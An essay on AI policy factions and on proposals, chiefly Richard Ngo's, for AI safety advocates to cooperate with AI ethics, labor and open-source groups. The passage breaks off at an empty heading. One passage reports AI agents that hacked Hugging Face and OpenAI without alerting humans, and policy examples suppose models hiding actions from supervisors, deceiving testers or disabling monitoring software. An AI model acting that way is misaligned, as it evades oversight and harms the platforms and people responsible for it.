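# Cooperation between AI safety advocates and AI ethics, labor and open-source groups

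## Who are the rival groups, and what separates them?

Several groups want to influence how governments and companies handle artificial intelligence (AI), and some of them have treated each other as competitors for years. Safety advocates mainly try to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. AI ethics researchers study and oppose the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labor and unaccountable corporate power. Labor unions bargain and lobby over how AI affects work. Open-source developers publish AI software and models for anyone to use.

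People in and around the safety camp have urged safety advocates to share credit with AI ethics, labor and open-source groups, form coalitions with them and stop treating them as enemies. Whether that is good advice depends partly on how much the groups' aims conflict, which is harder to judge than the tone of their arguments suggests.

### The four groups

Safety advocates worry most about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) cites prominent advocates such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Safety organizations want different laws. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants work on the most advanced systems shut down. PauseAI holds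 protests for a pause. Public First, a political network funded largely by the AI company Anthropic, backs candidates of both parties and wants binding rules for the companies that build the most capable models.

The AI safety movement began protesting only recently. For most of its history it has played what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game", in which people take jobs at the leading AI companies, in government or at think tanks and press for caution from there. This approach has influenced legislation. Safety advocates working within regulatory bodies championed the requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 for transparency and for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

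The best-known figure in AI ethics is probably Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Ruha Benjamin founded the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab. These researchers worry about facial recognition and hiring software that reproduce old prejudices, about mass surveillance, and about a few technology companies gaining unchecked power. These problems are largely under way already. Laws that address them regulate particular uses of AI and hold companies accountable for the results. Some in this camp also argue that talk of a future superintelligence distracts from these problems.

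Unions share a fear for their members' jobs, pay and control over their work, but they have no common position on AI. Kate Gage describes several blocs in *The AI Factions*, a guide to US AI politics. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors help fund the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC whose stated goal is to make AI industry money toxic in politics. (A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates.) The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America are fighting for consent and compensation when companies train models on creative work. The building trades want the construction jobs that data centers bring, and they resist talk of a moratorium. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, has not reconciled these positions. A safety advocate who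 wants labor as an ally therefore has to choose which unions to work with, since a proposal to halt data centers would please some unions but threaten jobs that others want.

Open-source developers are the loosest of the four groups. Many of them work with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share such work, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for wider access to AI. They share a fear that a few large companies will control the technology, perhaps with the help of safety rules that only large companies can afford to meet, but they disagree about the remedy. According to Gage, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz uses the slogan "democratize AI" to mean deregulation of open source, while Mozilla uses it to mean public ownership and access. Open-source developers conflict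 with safety advocates because a developer who has published a model's parameters cannot recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Effective altruism

Much of the suspicion of AI safety advocates is really suspicion of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time. It began in Oxford around 2009, when Toby Ord and William MacAskill took up the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that anyone who can prevent suffering ought to do so. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* recounts that its members started with malaria nets and later reasoned that, if future generations count as much as the present one, preventing extinction saves the most lives, a view called longtermism. According to Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, by 2019 the movement's leading thinkers considered rogue AI the most pressing existential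 threat of the next century, and 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization within the movement, was recommending work on it, which gave AI safety a supply of staff. The money has come mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now renamed Coefficient Giving. (Justen discloses that his own employer receives some of it.) Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker, was at first a severe critic of AI safety work. He now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. Outsiders who see a single network of donors, researchers and company executives therefore have grounds for doing so, and the fraud conviction of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, a high-profile supporter of effective altruism, gave them another reason for distrust. Still, the two groups are distinct. According to Texas Public Radio,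 effective altruists generally pay for safety work, while safety advocates do the research and campaign for regulation.

### The dispute over "near-term" and "long-term"

People often say that AI ethics researchers deal with "near-term" harms and safety advocates with "long-term" ones. This shorthand spread in 2023, when the two camps quarreled openly. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but many who worked on AI policy objected, some angrily.

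In December 2023, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, a paper co-written by Luke Thorburn, argued that the division into two opposed camps is a false binary. It objects first to the camps' labels. "Near-term" belittles people as short-sighted, and it is inaccurate because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" flatters those who apply it to themselves, and it is probably wrong too, since failures to control AI could do significant harm within a decade, if they have not already. The paper also finds fault with the obvious substitutes, "ethics" and "safety". Some of the most prominent moral philosophers who work on AI are longtermists, so "ethics" is an odd name for their critics. Using "safety" only for the risk of human extinction implies that algorithmic discrimination is not a safety matter for the people it harms. The paper settles on "Ethics"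 and "Alignment", capitalized, as names for two stereotypes.

On this account, safety advocates and ethics researchers disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, more than about when it might arrive. Safety advocates generally think that if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually build autonomous systems that people cannot control. Ethics researchers consider that outcome negligibly likely for the foreseeable future, if not impossible. This difference affects how urgent each side considers the problem, how it would divide resources, what regulation it considers proportionate and how it judges the other's motives. Those who see the risk as negligible can suspect people who keep raising it of promoting AI companies, because the warnings make the companies' products sound more impressive, while those who see it as substantial can find it reckless to dismiss.

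The paper is better evidence of what each side resents than of how many people share the resentment. It withholds many references to protect individuals, and some of its material is anecdotal, such as the account of safety researchers who questioned people at ethics conferences so directly that it felt like interrogation. Others have since measured how separate the two research communities are. The factual disagreement has also lasted. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* shows several left-wing publications repeating the idea that language models only predict likely words, which the writer Cory Doctorow shortened to "spicy autocomplete machine". Readers who accept this idea see little reason to discuss uncontrollable AI.

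Events in 2026 made the two time labels even less useful. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that swarms of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting any human. The episode was a loss of control, though nowhere near an extinction, and it caused immediate harm, including to an open-source platform.

### What the groups compete for

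They quarrel most loudly over attention. Ethics researchers who had struggled for years to interest the press in algorithmic discrimination saw warnings about extinction fill the headlines within months, and the 2023 paper reports that some safety people gloated. Safety advocates complain in turn that they long risked mockery and damaged job prospects for raising their concerns.

It is less clear that competition for money separates the groups. Ethics researchers say that funding for existential risk comes at the expense of work on current harms, but some safety advocates dispute this. Longtermist donors choose safety for longtermist reasons, so a grant from Moskovitz to a safety laboratory might not otherwise have gone to the Algorithmic Justice League. Competition for money is easier to show among safety groups. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht expects employees of the leading AI companies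 to grow very rich when those companies go public and to look for political causes to fund. He counts only a handful of safety advocacy organizations in Washington that could take the money, and thinks they have every incentive to protect their positions.

The groups also compete for scarce seats at official meetings. The ethics side complains that safety advocates have been more organized, better at placing sympathizers in influential posts and better at getting governments to describe the problem in safety terms. That complaint has lost some of its force in Washington, since Gage judges that both camps lack power in the Trump White House. They may compete for seats again in a future administration.

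The groups' rivalry is most substantial over legislation, because a bill can give one group what it wants by taking something from another. Leicht describes a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that House members Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented. It would write the most ambitious state rules for frontier AI (the most capable models) into federal law, make them easier to enforce and strengthen the federal center that sets AI standards. In exchange, the industry would get federal preemption of many state AI laws, which would stop states from making or enforcing them. A safety advocate might reasonably accept that trade, but a union or civil rights group could lose what it has won in state legislatures in return for a rule it never asked for.

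Two groups can still want the same rule for different reasons. Take a law that requires companies to let outside auditors test an AI model before release. An ethics researcher could support it because the auditors might discover that the model marks down job applicants with foreign names. A safety advocate could support it because they might discover that the model hides its actions from the people supervising it. Neither has to accept the other's reasons. Their agreement would extend only to the wording of the law, and they would argue again over which tests to include and which auditors to appoint. A looser agreement of this kind formed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium's opponents ranged from Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the left to Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley on the right, and they presumably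 held different views of AI.

### Six factions in US politics

The November 6 edition of *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), published three days after the US midterm elections, divides AI politics into six factions.

- **Tech Right:** investors and executives who expect abundance from AI, think regulation protects established firms and helps China, and want one federal law to override the states.
- **AI Safety:** people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for the leading companies now, with both parties committed to them.
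- **AI Ethics:** a faction with influence but, in Gage's account, no political spending.
- **AI Populists:** people who think the trouble lies in who controls AI and not in the technology, and who want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry.
- **MAGA Populists:** Trump supporters who have turned against data centers and distrust the large technology companies.
- **Pragmatists:** people who shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

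Labor and open-source developers have no faction of their own on this map. The teachers' unions appear as funders of the AI Populists, and the other unions are scattered or absent. Open-source developers are divided between the Tech Right, which includes Andreessen Horowitz's founders, and the AI Populists, whose demand for public ownership resembles Mozilla's. This seems about right for electoral politics, but it makes the map a poor guide to what either group wants outside elections.

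It also matters who drew the map. Gage is executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, which helps progressive organizations use new technology. When Higher Ground Labs launched the institute, it promised a hub that would "propel Democratic groups and the progressive movement forward". Gage describes the AI Populists as the accountability wing of that movement, so she is mapping her own side as well as its opponents. Someone starting from different material would find different groups. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used an AI system to summarize the views of about 740 accounts on X and sort them into five clusters. Safety advocates filled two, one optimistic about institutions and one much gloomier, and "Open Source Democratizers" filled a third. No cluster was named for ethics or labor, which may reflect who posts about AI on X more than who has a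 stake in it.

People and organizations cross all these lines. The largest single donor to the Guardrails Alliance in Gage's earlier edition was an OpenAI employee, who gave $200,000 to help make the AI industry's money toxic. PauseAI's US branch accepts members with any worry about AI, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that the progressive Greg Casar was looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans in Congress on AI surveillance. In September 2026, Sanders and Bannon appeared at the same conference in Washington to call for government oversight and significant restrictions on AI development, though Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and China cut off entirely from American AI.

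## What do the proposals ask of safety advocates, and why?

In July 2024 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued that safety advocates were provoking much of the hostility they met. His post, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, appeared on LessWrong, a web forum where many safety advocates discuss strategy. Academics had been asking safety and ethics researchers to make peace for years, mostly on the grounds that the two sides misunderstood each other. Ngo instead thought that his own side was gathering power in a way that was bound to alarm everyone else.

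### Ngo's argument

Ngo starts from the claim that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power. The word "structurally" leaves motives out of it. A person who raises ten million dollars to save humanity and a person who raises it out of vanity both end up with ten million dollars, and an outsider has no good way to tell them apart. Ngo does not accuse anyone of selfishness, and he grants that nobody gets anything done without some of this behavior. He gives six examples of what safety advocates do:

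- raise a lot of money
- seek influence inside governments and companies
- try to control how AI systems get their values
- favor people who worry about AI risk when they give out jobs and grants
- try to keep research and model parameters out of public hands
- recruit students, some of them still in high school

Most charities raise money and recruit, but trying to decide an AI system's values or keep a model's parameters private is more unusual because it limits what everyone else can do.

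Ngo thinks safety advocates do more of this than most other advocacy groups, for three reasons. First, they are more consequentialist, meaning they judge actions by their results, and anyone who reasons backwards from a desired result soon notices that power would help. (People who think in terms of duties or character are more likely to find that step distasteful.) Second, they feel more urgency and responsibility, since many of them expect the rest of the world to act too late and believe someone needs a central plan. Third, they focus on a narrow elite with similar motives, which Ngo attributes to the movement's youth, the abstractness of the risks and the lasting influence of its founders. When readers pressed him, he added that the movement had also grown very fast.

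He then argues that people resist those who gather power, and names five kinds of backlash against AI safety. Critics attacked developers for not releasing their models publicly. They also attacked the concentration of funding among billionaire philanthropists. Journalists wrote about AI safety as though it were a conspiracy. AI ethics researchers demanded to know whose values the systems would be aligned to. An accelerationist movement, whose members want AI to develop as fast as possible, grew up around open-source AI.

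Ngo finds these reactions sensible, though they can seem unfair to someone who has a good argument for keeping a dangerous model private. People often decide to take something first and invent their arguments afterward, so outsiders do well to look past the argument to who would gain power. If he is right, an honest advocate can solve the problem only by gathering less power or accepting limits on it that other people can see, not by arguing better.

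Ngo thinks safety advocates should sometimes accept backlash, because people easily overestimate how much bad publicity matters and avoiding it is often worse than putting up with it. But damage to a reputation accumulates and encourages an "us vs them" mindset that makes it harder to work out what is true. He considers the quarrel over open source the clearest example.

Finally, Ngo argues that people who took advanced AI seriously early on could invest money, time and contacts in it, and that those investments will bring them much more power if AI becomes as important as they expect. Safety advocates have already helped found three leading AI companies. Few others have fought for control of AI so far, because few believed it was worth fighting for. Once they do, people skilled at power struggles will join in. Safety advocates could then gain or lose more, and Ngo expects any plan that depends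 on power to become harder to carry out.

### Legitimacy, competence and the word "ensure"

Ngo's first remedy is to put more weight on legitimacy, which means that the people affected by someone's influence accept it as rightful, even if they disagree. He has in mind work that informs the public and mechanisms that would keep power from becoming too concentrated, even after very capable AI arrives. This goes beyond public relations because, as he told one reader, prioritizing legitimacy makes it harder for advocates to get their own ideas implemented when others disagree.

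Ngo also wants safety advocates to care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI risk. Many capable people now make predictable mistakes because they don't take advanced AI very seriously. Ngo expects that to change as the dangers become less speculative, and then a sensible official from outside the movement will be more useful than a loyal one who panics. A reader objected that some risks can become obvious while others stay hidden. An official who has just learned to take AI-assisted hacking seriously may feel well informed and still overlook the risk of a model deceiving its testers. This criticism seems fair, and it applies more to Ngo's proposal about competence than to his proposal about legitimacy.

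Ngo's third recommendation is that safety advocates stop thinking it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well. He added it in an edit and wrote that it might matter most in practice. He argues that someone who must ensure an outcome has to treat everyone else as a possible obstacle, since anyone might be unreasonable enough to wreck the plan. She tries to control them, they resist, and their resistance worries her into trying harder. Ngo would exempt only the US president from this advice, and perhaps not even the president. He thinks everyone else should make contributions that help if the wider world cooperates. For example, a researcher might publish a good test for deceptive behavior in AI models and leave it to regulators, companies and unions to decide how to use it.

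He returned to the subject in a 2024 talk to effective altruists in Boston, which he published in March 2025. He divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. From about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the ideas. Then they founded organizations and made large bets, hoping that a few would succeed. In the third wave they influence national politics, where a failed bet can hurt more than the people who made it. Bad AI regulation, unlike a failed start-up, can harm a whole country.

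Ngo used environmentalism as a warning. He claimed that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, though he acknowledged that this was controversial. He could imagine safety advocates doing comparable damage. Blocking open-source AI might stall research into how models work internally, and centralizing power over AI might make it easier for an AI to take over. The 2024 post had been about how others would react to safety advocates. In the talk, he added that safety advocates might be wrong and might do harm despite good intentions, as he believed environmentalists had.

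In the talk, Ngo also offered a theory of why people who fear AI come into conflict with each other. He said some fear anarchy, in which a small terrorist group uses AI to build a biological weapon, and they want central control. Others fear that a few governments, companies or AI systems will hold all the power, and they want AI spread widely. Ngo associated the fear of anarchy with Democrats, and the fear of concentrated power with Republicans and Elon Musk. He wanted regulation with checks and balances that both sides could trust, modeled on the US Constitution, but admitted that he did not know how to achieve it. He told listeners that he leaned toward the Republican side, and advised them to take his claims at about 80 percent of the strength with which he stated them. One reader replied that the American left had used antitrust law to fight concentrated corporate power for years. That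 is a good objection, and AI ethics researchers, who share this fear, also fit badly into a scheme that assigns it to the right.

### Earlier proposals for peace

Effective altruists had heard a milder version of this advice in 2017. In *Considering Considerateness*, Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argued that communities of people who try to do good should be exceptionally considerate, meaning friendly, reliable and attentive to what others want. The direct benefits of a considerate act are usually small, but the indirect benefits can be large because such acts build trust and a good reputation. One member's rudeness can damage both for the whole community. The three also acknowledged that considerateness has downsides and that some circumstances call for doing without it.

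In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute called the two sides of the AI debate "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed dividing people differently. "Societalists" would be those who want AI to benefit society, whether now or in a century, and "intellectualists" would be those who develop AI for its own sake. Baum saw three kinds of work that societalists could share without either side giving anything up. They could persuade more AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work. They could do technical research that helps with any AI system, such as the 2016 paper on avoiding unintended harm by Dario Amodei (later the head of Anthropic) and several others. And they could press for policies that stay useful as the technology changes, such as bringing more people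 with AI expertise into government.

Baum recommends talking mostly about near-term issues because AI researchers and officials find those easier to accept, and he hopes that some of the people recruited this way will come to care about the long term. An ethics researcher could reasonably feel used by this approach. At the end of the paper, Baum openly rewrites a passage in which Kate Crawford, a well-known critic of the futurists, calls talk of existential threats a distraction. His version criticizes the intellectualists and lists existential risk among the serious issues, so it uses her words against her original point.

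Still, part of Baum's forecast has held up. He expected concern for society to extend to more advanced AI as that AI came closer. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group from the ethics side, stated that it takes long-term risks from highly powerful AI seriously. It continued to object that "superintelligence" and "Artificial General Intelligence" receive outsized attention when highly capable models already need urgent governance. One organization's statement is weak evidence of a trend, and nobody has shown that bridging papers contributed to it.

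Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that researchers focused on near-term and long-term concerns need each other's work. Today's policies, research directions and collaborations could shape what happens much later, so those who worry about the distant future have a stake in current disputes over privacy and bias. Researchers working on those disputes could use the long-termists' forecasts and contingency planning.

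Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went after the distinction itself. They found that the two labels mix up four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the researcher study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does she study immediate effects or effects far in the future?
- **Certainty:** does she prefer problems that people understand well, or will she take on speculative ones?
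- **Extremity:** does she consider effects of every size or concentrate on the largest?

Each question allows answers anywhere along a scale. Treating the questions separately makes it easier to notice a neglected topic, the lasting effects of existing AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. A safety advocate and an ethics researcher could both care about that, but both are likely to miss it when they sort issues into near-term and long-term.

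They also recommend that researchers state their own assumptions and try to understand other people's. Their example is a dispute between the computer scientist Oren Etzioni and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Etzioni replied to Bostrom by using a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two of Bostrom's defenders correctly pointed out that his argument never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. The two men disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already, and the idea of opposed camps had helped to obscure that. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) similarly asked people to distinguish between evaluating a particular risk and engaging in the politics of risk. For example, someone can think an estimate of extinction risk is too high without thinking that whoever made it is helping the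 AI companies.

A much more combative proposal appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, in a post arguing that safety and ethics people are fighting a shared battle. Its author argued that the harms both groups fear have one source, the power of a few AI companies to make decisions for everyone without oversight. In this view, the same companies are taking the risks whether language models are "stochastic parrots" (a critics' phrase for systems that only imitate the text they have seen) or the forerunners of a superintelligence. Both groups should therefore want to slow or halt research on advanced AI, reduce hype and increase public scrutiny. The author thought safety people should concede that the ethics side had been right about corporate power, and that ethics people could gain urgency and a focus on research from the safety side. The post also lists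 tactics, including newspaper articles, protests, competition law and copyright suits.

Baum looked for work that required no one to compromise. The Forum author wanted a political alliance against a common opponent, which is much more demanding. Readers found two weaknesses in that proposal. The groups might agree that someone should test AI models but disagree seriously over which tests to run. And if superintelligence is not coming, the expected harm from AI is much smaller. The benefits might then outweigh the harm, which weakens the case for fighting the companies at all. The author replied that the post was for people who already consider the current path too risky. That is a reasonable limit, but it leaves out anyone who thinks AI needs better rules but not a halt, including many unions and most open-source developers.

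### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) contains the most modest of the academic proposals, and possibly the most practical. It proposes that people with near-term and long-term concerns cooperate on selected policy projects that benefit both, while keeping their separate outlooks. The proposal draws on a concept from law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a policy but disagree about the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in the 1990s, partly to explain how judges with different theories of the law can agree on the outcome of a case.

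Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that requires companies to report serious AI incidents to a public office within two weeks. An ethics group supports it because people can see a pattern of wrongful welfare refusals only when someone collects the cases. A union supports it because scheduling software may be injuring warehouse workers. A safety group supports it because it wants to know when an AI agent disables the software that monitors it. If the bill covers all three kinds of incident, each group gets what it wants without having to say how likely it thinks a loss of control over AI is.

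Then an open-source developer objects. Thousands of people download her model, and she can't report what they do with it because she doesn't know. The groups can meet her objection by placing the reporting duty on companies that run AI systems for customers, but incidents involving privately downloaded models may then go unreported. At this point the coalition's members have to start making concessions for each other's support, and the safety group has to decide whether the rest of the bill is worth that gap.

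The supporters' old disagreement over which harms matter most comes back once the bill is law. The new office can afford to investigate perhaps thirty incidents a year, and the bill gives no guidance on choosing them because its supporters avoided that disagreement to get it passed. So this sort of agreement works best for rules that mainly burden people outside the coalition, and works badly for budgets and priorities, where more for one group means less for another. The supporters would do better to settle how the office will choose its cases while they still need each other's votes.

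### Five norms and how to test them

Most of this advice can be summarized as five norms, though none of the proposals lists all five and two of the norms go further than the proposals do. Each norm needs a test that an outsider could apply, because advice like "be more cooperative" is too vague to show whether anyone has followed it.

| Norm | Observable test | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Share credit | After a joint success, the safety group's announcement and its report to donors name the other groups and what each one did. | Nobody, where rivals are concerned. |
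| Consult affected groups early | The safety group met the people affected before it published a draft, and it can point to something they changed. | Nobody directly. It is a plausible extension of the case for considerateness that Schubert and colleagues make. |
| Describe rivals fairly | A rival who reads the safety group's summary of her position accepts it as accurate. | Prunkl and Whittlestone, directly. |
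| Do not block a rival's aims to advance one's own | The safety group's lobbying record shows no opposition to a rival's measure, and no bargaining it away, unless the measure itself raises the risk of catastrophe. | Baum and the Forum post, in spirit. |
| Accept checks on one's own influence | Someone outside the safety group can overrule it, and the group has complied when that happened. | Ngo, in his call for legitimacy and in his talk. |

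Of the proposals, sharing credit has the weakest backing. The nearest guidance, 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, deals with credit inside a single community. If one member takes an opportunity that another would have taken anyway, the other is free to do something else, and a fair account of credit includes the value of what the other does instead. Where people's choices are closely linked, 80,000 Hours recommends evaluating them as a single agent. This reasoning works for people who share a goal, but a safety group and a union share one only while they back the same bill, so this way of assigning credit would apply to that bill and little else. A safety group also has a motive to claim more than its share, since donors want to know what their money achieved.

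Early consultation resembles Ngo's remedy of informing the public, in which safety advocates explain their views to everyone else. But consultation also requires them to listen to other groups and let what they hear affect their plans. A union that first learns of a proposed moratorium on data centers from a press release has not been consulted, even if the safety group then politely explains its reasons.

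Fair description is the easiest norm to check, because a writer can ask the people described whether they accept the description. AlgorithmWatch would reject a safety advocate's claim that the ethics camp dismisses long-term risk, since it has written the opposite. The Forum post's author would reject an ethics researcher's claim that everyone in AI safety wants to help the companies. Baum's rewriting of Crawford might also fail, unless Crawford agreed that she would have put it that way. An untrue description can still pass, because a rival may approve it if it is flattering.

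The norm against blocking a rival's aims is the one most likely to require safety advocates to give up something they want. The Great American AI Act, for example, would pair stronger federal rules with preemption of state laws. Under the norm, a safety group could accept that deal only if it tried to save what unions and civil rights groups had won in the states. Pressing for an exemption for state employment and discrimination laws would be enough, even if the effort failed. The norm does not require safety advocates to support everything their rivals want. They can still oppose a developer who plans to publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

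Accepting checks on their power matters most where safety advocates are winning. Ngo pointed out in the discussion of his post that most proposals for AI safety regulation would let safety people decide which models are allowed. If a safety group drafts a licensing law and its former staff then run the licensing office, outsiders will suspect that the group wrote the law to gain power. The group could avoid some of this suspicion by including in the law a board with seats for labor, consumers and independent developers, and by accepting the board's decisions even when it dislikes them.

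### Prudence, humility and fairness

People who recommend cooperation give different reasons for it, and the reasons don't always recommend the same thing.

The simplest reason the proposals give is prudence. If people resist those who push them around, a group that pushes less will get more done. Ngo relies mainly on this argument, as do Schubert and colleagues. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Why altruists should be cooperative* shows that it can persuade people with a single overriding aim. The paper concludes that those who want above all to prevent extreme suffering will do so more effectively by cooperating. But prudence gives no reason to be considerate toward a group too weak to retaliate, and it gives a reason to fake consideration if faking is easier and nobody will find out.

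The case for humility is that the rivals may be right. Ngo made this case most explicitly in his talk, saying that as AI advances nearly everyone will come to worry about safety, that perhaps half of those people will be making things worse, and that nobody knows which half. The Forum author gives a concrete example, crediting the ethics side with understanding corporate power first. Humility gives safety advocates a reason to listen even to groups that cannot hurt them. But that reason is weaker when they have less to learn, and an advocate who has studied a question for ten years may honestly conclude that a particular critic has nothing to teach her about it.

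The fairness argument is that people who will have to live with a decision are entitled to a say in it, even if they are powerless or wrong. The Forum author uses this argument against the AI companies, which impose risks on people who never agreed to them, but it applies to safety advocates too. A pause in AI development would delay new medicines, destroy some jobs and protect others, and the people affected would not have agreed to that either. An advocate may answer that extinction would be worse for all of them, which is a reason for them to accept the pause but does not give her the right to decide for them.

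Suppose a small association of court interpreters wants limits on machine translation at trials, and a safety group is drafting a bill that would turn the state's only AI office toward the most capable models. The interpreters have no money and few votes, so the safety group has no prudential reason to contact them. Humility is a modest reason to do so, since interpreters may know something about how AI systems fail when nobody in the room can check the output. Fairness is a strong reason, because the bill would take away the only officials who might have heard the interpreters' complaint. Ngo argued mostly from prudence, which is understandable given his audience, but his argument therefore gives safety groups much more reason to consider the interests of unions and large open-source companies than those of the interpreters.

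### Objections to Ngo

The first readers of Ngo's post noticed that he worked for OpenAI. The company says it aims to build the most powerful technology humanity has ever invented, and he was telling its critics to seek less power. Ngo added a disclosure when readers asked for one, and explained that he had focused on AI safety because people already expect companies to seek power and distrust them for it. One reader replied that this understated how odd his position was, since much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from acquiring far more power. A more charitable critic said that a tobacco company employee can still have useful advice for people who worry about smoking, as long as he says where he works.

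Ngo's job has no bearing on whether outsiders react badly to people who gather power. But it does raise a problem that his post leaves open, which is that influence over AI shifts toward the companies if safety advocates hold back and the companies do not. Ngo wants advocates to work on mechanisms against concentrated power, but getting those mechanisms enacted over the objections of very rich firms also takes power.

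Other readers thought that Ngo's term covered any effective advocacy. One of them imagined Alice, who goes to a networking event in the hope of finding a job in housing policy. The reader argued that it would be absurd to call this power-seeking, even though it increases her influence. Ngo compared such acts to grains of sand, which form a heap only in large numbers. One event would not count, but the term would fit Alice if she took every chance to pitch herself to the most powerful people she could find. He said that safety advocates show this pattern significantly more than other communities do. Asked whether he was sure, given the records of the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society, he said that he had only compared them with most advocacy groups and that it was unreasonable to demand certainty.

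Still, it was reasonable to ask for evidence, because Ngo offers none that compares safety advocates with other movements, such as their budgets relative to their membership or the number of officials they have placed. He bases the claim on three causes, which are plausible but would also fit several religious and political movements. His argument still holds without the comparison, since people may resist a group that gathers power even if other groups gather just as much. But it doesn't show that safety advocates have brought more trouble on themselves than others would have in their place.

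Some readers denied that there was a single community to describe. For example, Lightcone, an organization in the movement, could not receive grants recommended by Open Philanthropy. Ngo compared this objection to an Episcopalian telling a Jewish neighbor that he shares no power base with the Baptists, since outsiders hardly see differences that matter a great deal to insiders. He agreed, however, that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking organizations in the movement.

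If every strategy attracts criticism, Ngo's list of backlashes does not show that power-seeking caused them. One reader made this point by joking about a future post on how society defends itself against people who pursue legitimacy, in which critics attack those who try to persuade the public, powerful people refuse to go along with cooperative plans, and conspiracy theories spread anyway. Readers pressed the objection hardest over the accelerationists, who would presumably have opposed any rule that slowed AI down. Ngo answered that safety advocates' hostility to open source had helped turn scattered anonymous accounts into an organized political force, because a movement forms more easily when it has an enemy. He said he knew principled libertarians who had moved toward the accelerationists because they opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most capable models. A few acquaintances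 are limited evidence for a claim about a national movement, and showing whether backlash reduced safety advocates' influence would require evidence from the political record.

One reader also objected that there is a fine line between cooperating with others and no longer advocating policies that the companies and their allies dislike. (Others fear that a broad coalition would drop the safety agenda altogether.) Ngo replied that he had never called power-seeking wrong. He said it has a downside that people tend to overlook, though an advocate may decide that a policy is worth it. In his view, even a tactful movement provokes a defensive reaction when it gains power, and anyone who thinks they can avoid this by being clever is mostly fooling themselves.

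That answer is consistent, but it doesn't help the advocate decide when a policy is worth its drawbacks. Her decision depends largely on how dangerous she thinks AI is. One critic told Ngo that neither legitimacy nor competence was likely to work, and that success would need people with a rare combination of qualities in positions of power, under constraints. Ngo suspected a bias. He thought that people who expect doom are drawn to strategies of control, and that a mistaken estimate of the danger makes those strategies seem like the only ones left. The critic denied this and said they just disagreed about what would work. Talking about cooperation could not settle the disagreement, because it rests on how likely uncontrollable AI is, the same question that divides safety advocates from ethics researchers.

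The harshest review came later and gave the post a score of zero. The reviewer accepted its factual statements but thought Ngo had badly underestimated American polarization. He argued that Americans have sorted themselves into parties by identity, and that under the current electoral system any issue that becomes important to voters becomes partisan. Safety advocates need public attention to get laws passed, but in his view that attention will split the public, however considerate the advocates are.

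Ngo had already partly conceded this. In his talk he worried that AI safety would become as polarized as the two parties, with its two camps almost at war, and said that he did not know how to prevent it. He suggested personal contact across the divide and rules with enough checks for both sides to trust. If the reviewer is right, those would help only a little. The early record is less bleak than he expected, though. In July 2025, after AI had already become a prominent issue, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, although senators could vote that way to defend their states' powers without any view of AI risk. A split between the parties also would not decide how the groups treat each other, since a union and a safety organization can work together or fall out whichever party controls Congress.

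## Have AI safety and AI ethics researchers cooperated?

A few AI safety and AI ethics researchers have cooperated since at least 2021. Outsiders mostly remember the two groups' 2023 quarrel, which began in March with the open letter on pausing AI development.

### The pause letter and the reply

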